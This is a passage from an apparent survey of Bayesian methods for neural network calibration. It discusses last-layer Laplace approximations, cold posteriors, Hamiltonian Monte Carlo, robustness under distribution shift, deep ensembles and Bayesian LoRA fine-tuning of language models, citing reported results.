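where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights are most certain.

In the earlier example with one input, the difference between the two logits was $x$ for all $x$ above 2, so the confidence at $x = 10$ was 0.99995. If the last-layer weight on this feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the confidence is about 0.83 at $x = 10$ and at all larger $x$. But this variance also lowers the confidence at the edge of the training data, from 0.88 to 0.78. With a variance of 0.25, the confidence at the edge falls only to 0.84, but it rises to 0.96 far from the data.

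The theorem requires fixed ReLU features, two classes and some uncertainty in every direction of the last layer's weights. It doesn't require the normal distribution to be a good approximation of the posterior, so any wide enough distribution would work. It also doesn't guarantee a limit near 0.5.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart. They chose the prior variance to give a low loss on validation images and high uncertainty on noise. Average confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 was 99% for the ordinary network, 98% after temperature scaling and 51% with the Laplace approximation. But the approximation also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96% to 76%, which may have made the network underconfident.

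The results were mixed for more than two classes, where the theorem doesn't apply. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 99% to 17%, but a handwritten-digit network's average confidence stayed at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered the digit network's average confidence to 56%.

### Sharpened posteriors

If the prior and the model are right, no other way of using the training data can give better predictions on average than the exact posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested whether this holds in practice by sampling from

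$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto p(w \mid D)^{1/T}$$

The posterior temperature $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, which acts on the logits. Setting $T = 1$ gives the true posterior. A lower $T$ gives a sharper, "cold" posterior, which in effect counts every training example $1/T$ times. At $T = 0.1$, weights that were three times as probable as others become 59,049 times as probable.

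Wenzel and colleagues found that sharpening improved a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text network that classified film reviews. At $T = 1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Below $T = 0.1$, the ResNet's accuracy and cross-entropy improved greatly, and its ECE and Brier score also improved. The text network did best at $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Inaccurate sampling could have caused this effect, but the sampler agreed with a more exact method on small networks with artificial data. In those tests $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires when the data come from the model. On the real datasets, changing the batch size didn't remove the effect.

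Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior, a normal distribution with variance 1 for each weight. A ResNet with weights drawn from this prior typically assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief. But changing the variance did not remove the benefit of sharpening. The benefit was larger in deeper and wider networks, which also suggests that the prior is partly responsible.

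### Near-exact sampling

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to the true posterior by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method treats the weights as the position of a particle, simulates the particle's movement over the loss surface and takes its position after a long path as the next sample. For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations on the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, so HMC at this scale is impractical outside research.

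At $T = 1$, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks, 86.5% for variational inference and 83.4% for a single network. It also had the lowest cross-entropy. But HMC was underconfident, and the ensemble and variational inference were better calibrated even though they approximate the posterior less accurately.

These results also challenge the need for sharpening. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code and found that the benefit of sharpening on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, which they had not used in training their own networks. The usual formula for the posterior counts each image only once, however many altered copies the network sees, so some sharpening may be a reasonable correction when augmentation is used.

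Augmentation can't explain the text result, because the film-review network of Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues used the same design and found the best accuracy and cross-entropy at $T = 1$, though a slightly lower temperature gave a better ECE. They used a different sampler and a prior variance of 1/40, compared with 1 for Wenzel and colleagues. Either difference could account for the disagreement, although Izmailov and colleagues' results depended little on the prior variance.

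Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer another explanation. They argue that common priors assume far more label noise than datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain, since their labels are mostly correct. If a second annotator would almost always give the same label, one label is strong evidence, and sharpening the posterior gives it more weight. This explanation depends on clean labels, so it gives no reason to sharpen on tasks where annotators often disagree.

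### Weakness under distribution shift

HMC did surprisingly badly on shifted data, for which researchers often recommend Bayesian methods. Across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, its accuracy averaged 70.9%, compared with 71.0% for a single network, 75.4% for variational inference and 77.0% for the ensemble. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

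Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the training loss. The posterior of these weights is therefore the same as their prior, and each posterior sample gives them random values. If noise then brightens the corners of a test image, these random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise.

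The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. Adding fog to MNIST images or changing their brightness reduced the accuracy of one Bayesian version of a small convolutional network to chance, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. A prior with low variance in the directions in which the training data do not vary made the networks more robust.

A model can lose accuracy under distribution shift without becoming very overconfident. When Seligmann and colleagues evaluated the original HMC samples on their severely corrupted images, accuracy was only 59.2%, but average confidence had also fallen, to 64.6%, giving an ECE of 5.5%. Their single network was more accurate, at 68.9%, but its average confidence was 90.6%. The two were probably trained differently, since the single network's accuracy of 92.5% on clean images suggests that it used data augmentation.

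### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, instead describe them as an effective way to approximate the posterior average. In their view, Bayesian methods are defined by averaging over weights instead of choosing one setting. Each ensemble member is a highly probable solution, and members trained from different starting points can explain the data in very different ways. A Laplace approximation describes the region around one solution in more detail but misses the other solutions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) likewise argues that even a crude approximation to the average is usually better than a single solution.

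Izmailov and colleagues measured how far each method's probabilities were from those given by the HMC samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.136 for variational inference and 0.190 for a single network. By this measure, the ensemble was closer to the posterior average than variational inference was, even though variational inference is designed to approximate it.

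An ensemble gives every member the same weight, however probable its solution is, so adding members doesn't bring it steadily closer to the true posterior. In the comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, the distance to HMC was 0.144 for the ensemble, 0.132 for dropout, 0.130 for SWAG and 0.107 for an ensemble of SWAG models. The HMC reference is itself uncertain, since critics of the samples point out that separate runs disagree on some predictions.

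Ensembles do well on shifted data, where HMC does badly, so closeness to the posterior can't explain their performance there either. They may be more robust because ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unused weights in every member. The Bayesian description fits what ensembles compute, but it doesn't show why they are well calibrated.

Wilson and Izmailov also defend sharpening from a Bayesian perspective, but Wenzel and colleagues reject their claim that a sharpened posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a modified likelihood. For example, squaring class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which don't sum to 1 as class probabilities must. Rescaling them to sum to 1 changes how the result depends on the network's weights.

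### Larger networks and fine-tuned language models

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) argues that variational inference works on large networks, where it long had a reputation for failing. Its evidence comes from IVON, an optimizer that learns a variance for each weight during training. When used to train ResNets and the language model GPT-2 from scratch, IVON matched or outperformed Adam, with better predictive uncertainty and nearly the same amount of computation. An earlier implementation reached only 84.2% accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison. *laplax* (2025) provides software for applying the Laplace approximation to networks written in JAX, a numerical computing library.

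Most of the recent Bayesian work on language models treats only the weights added in fine-tuning as uncertain. LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA update of rank 8 has about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million, which makes an approximate posterior feasible to compute. Lin and colleagues applied a variational version of LoRA to models of up to 30 billion parameters and report lower cross-entropy, competitive accuracy, and good calibration under distribution shift.

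*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several approximate Bayesian methods on Qwen3 models, including versions that accept images. Its results show why calibration needs attention, since ordinary fine-tuning can raise cross-entropy without lowering accuracy. On a small set of commonsense questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% and cross-entropy from 1.66 to 2.61. On mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy went from 50% to 51%, while cross-entropy rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

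On a standard set of science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with two of the leading Bayesian methods at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Bayesian methods had an advantage on commonsense questions when the training set was small, but the differences among all the methods shrank as it grew. On medical scans with heavy added noise, most of the Bayesian methods assigned more uncertainty to their mistakes than ordinary fine-tuning did, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

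The Bayesian methods also take more computation. Those that sample weights needed ten passes through the whole model for each prediction. The Laplace approximation avoided these repeated passes but used far more memory than the other methods as models grew. Daxberger and colleagues had found its overhead negligible when applied only to the last layer, but this version covers the added weights throughout the model.

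Samplawski and colleagues found a clearer benefit from Bayesian methods when a model's uncertainty determined which examples to label next. The task was to choose the equation that matched a plot. The model started with ten labelled plots and received ten more labels per round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower cross-entropy than ordinary fine-tuning. The best was ScalaBL, a variational method that learns only r variances per adapted layer, where r is the rank of the LoRA update.
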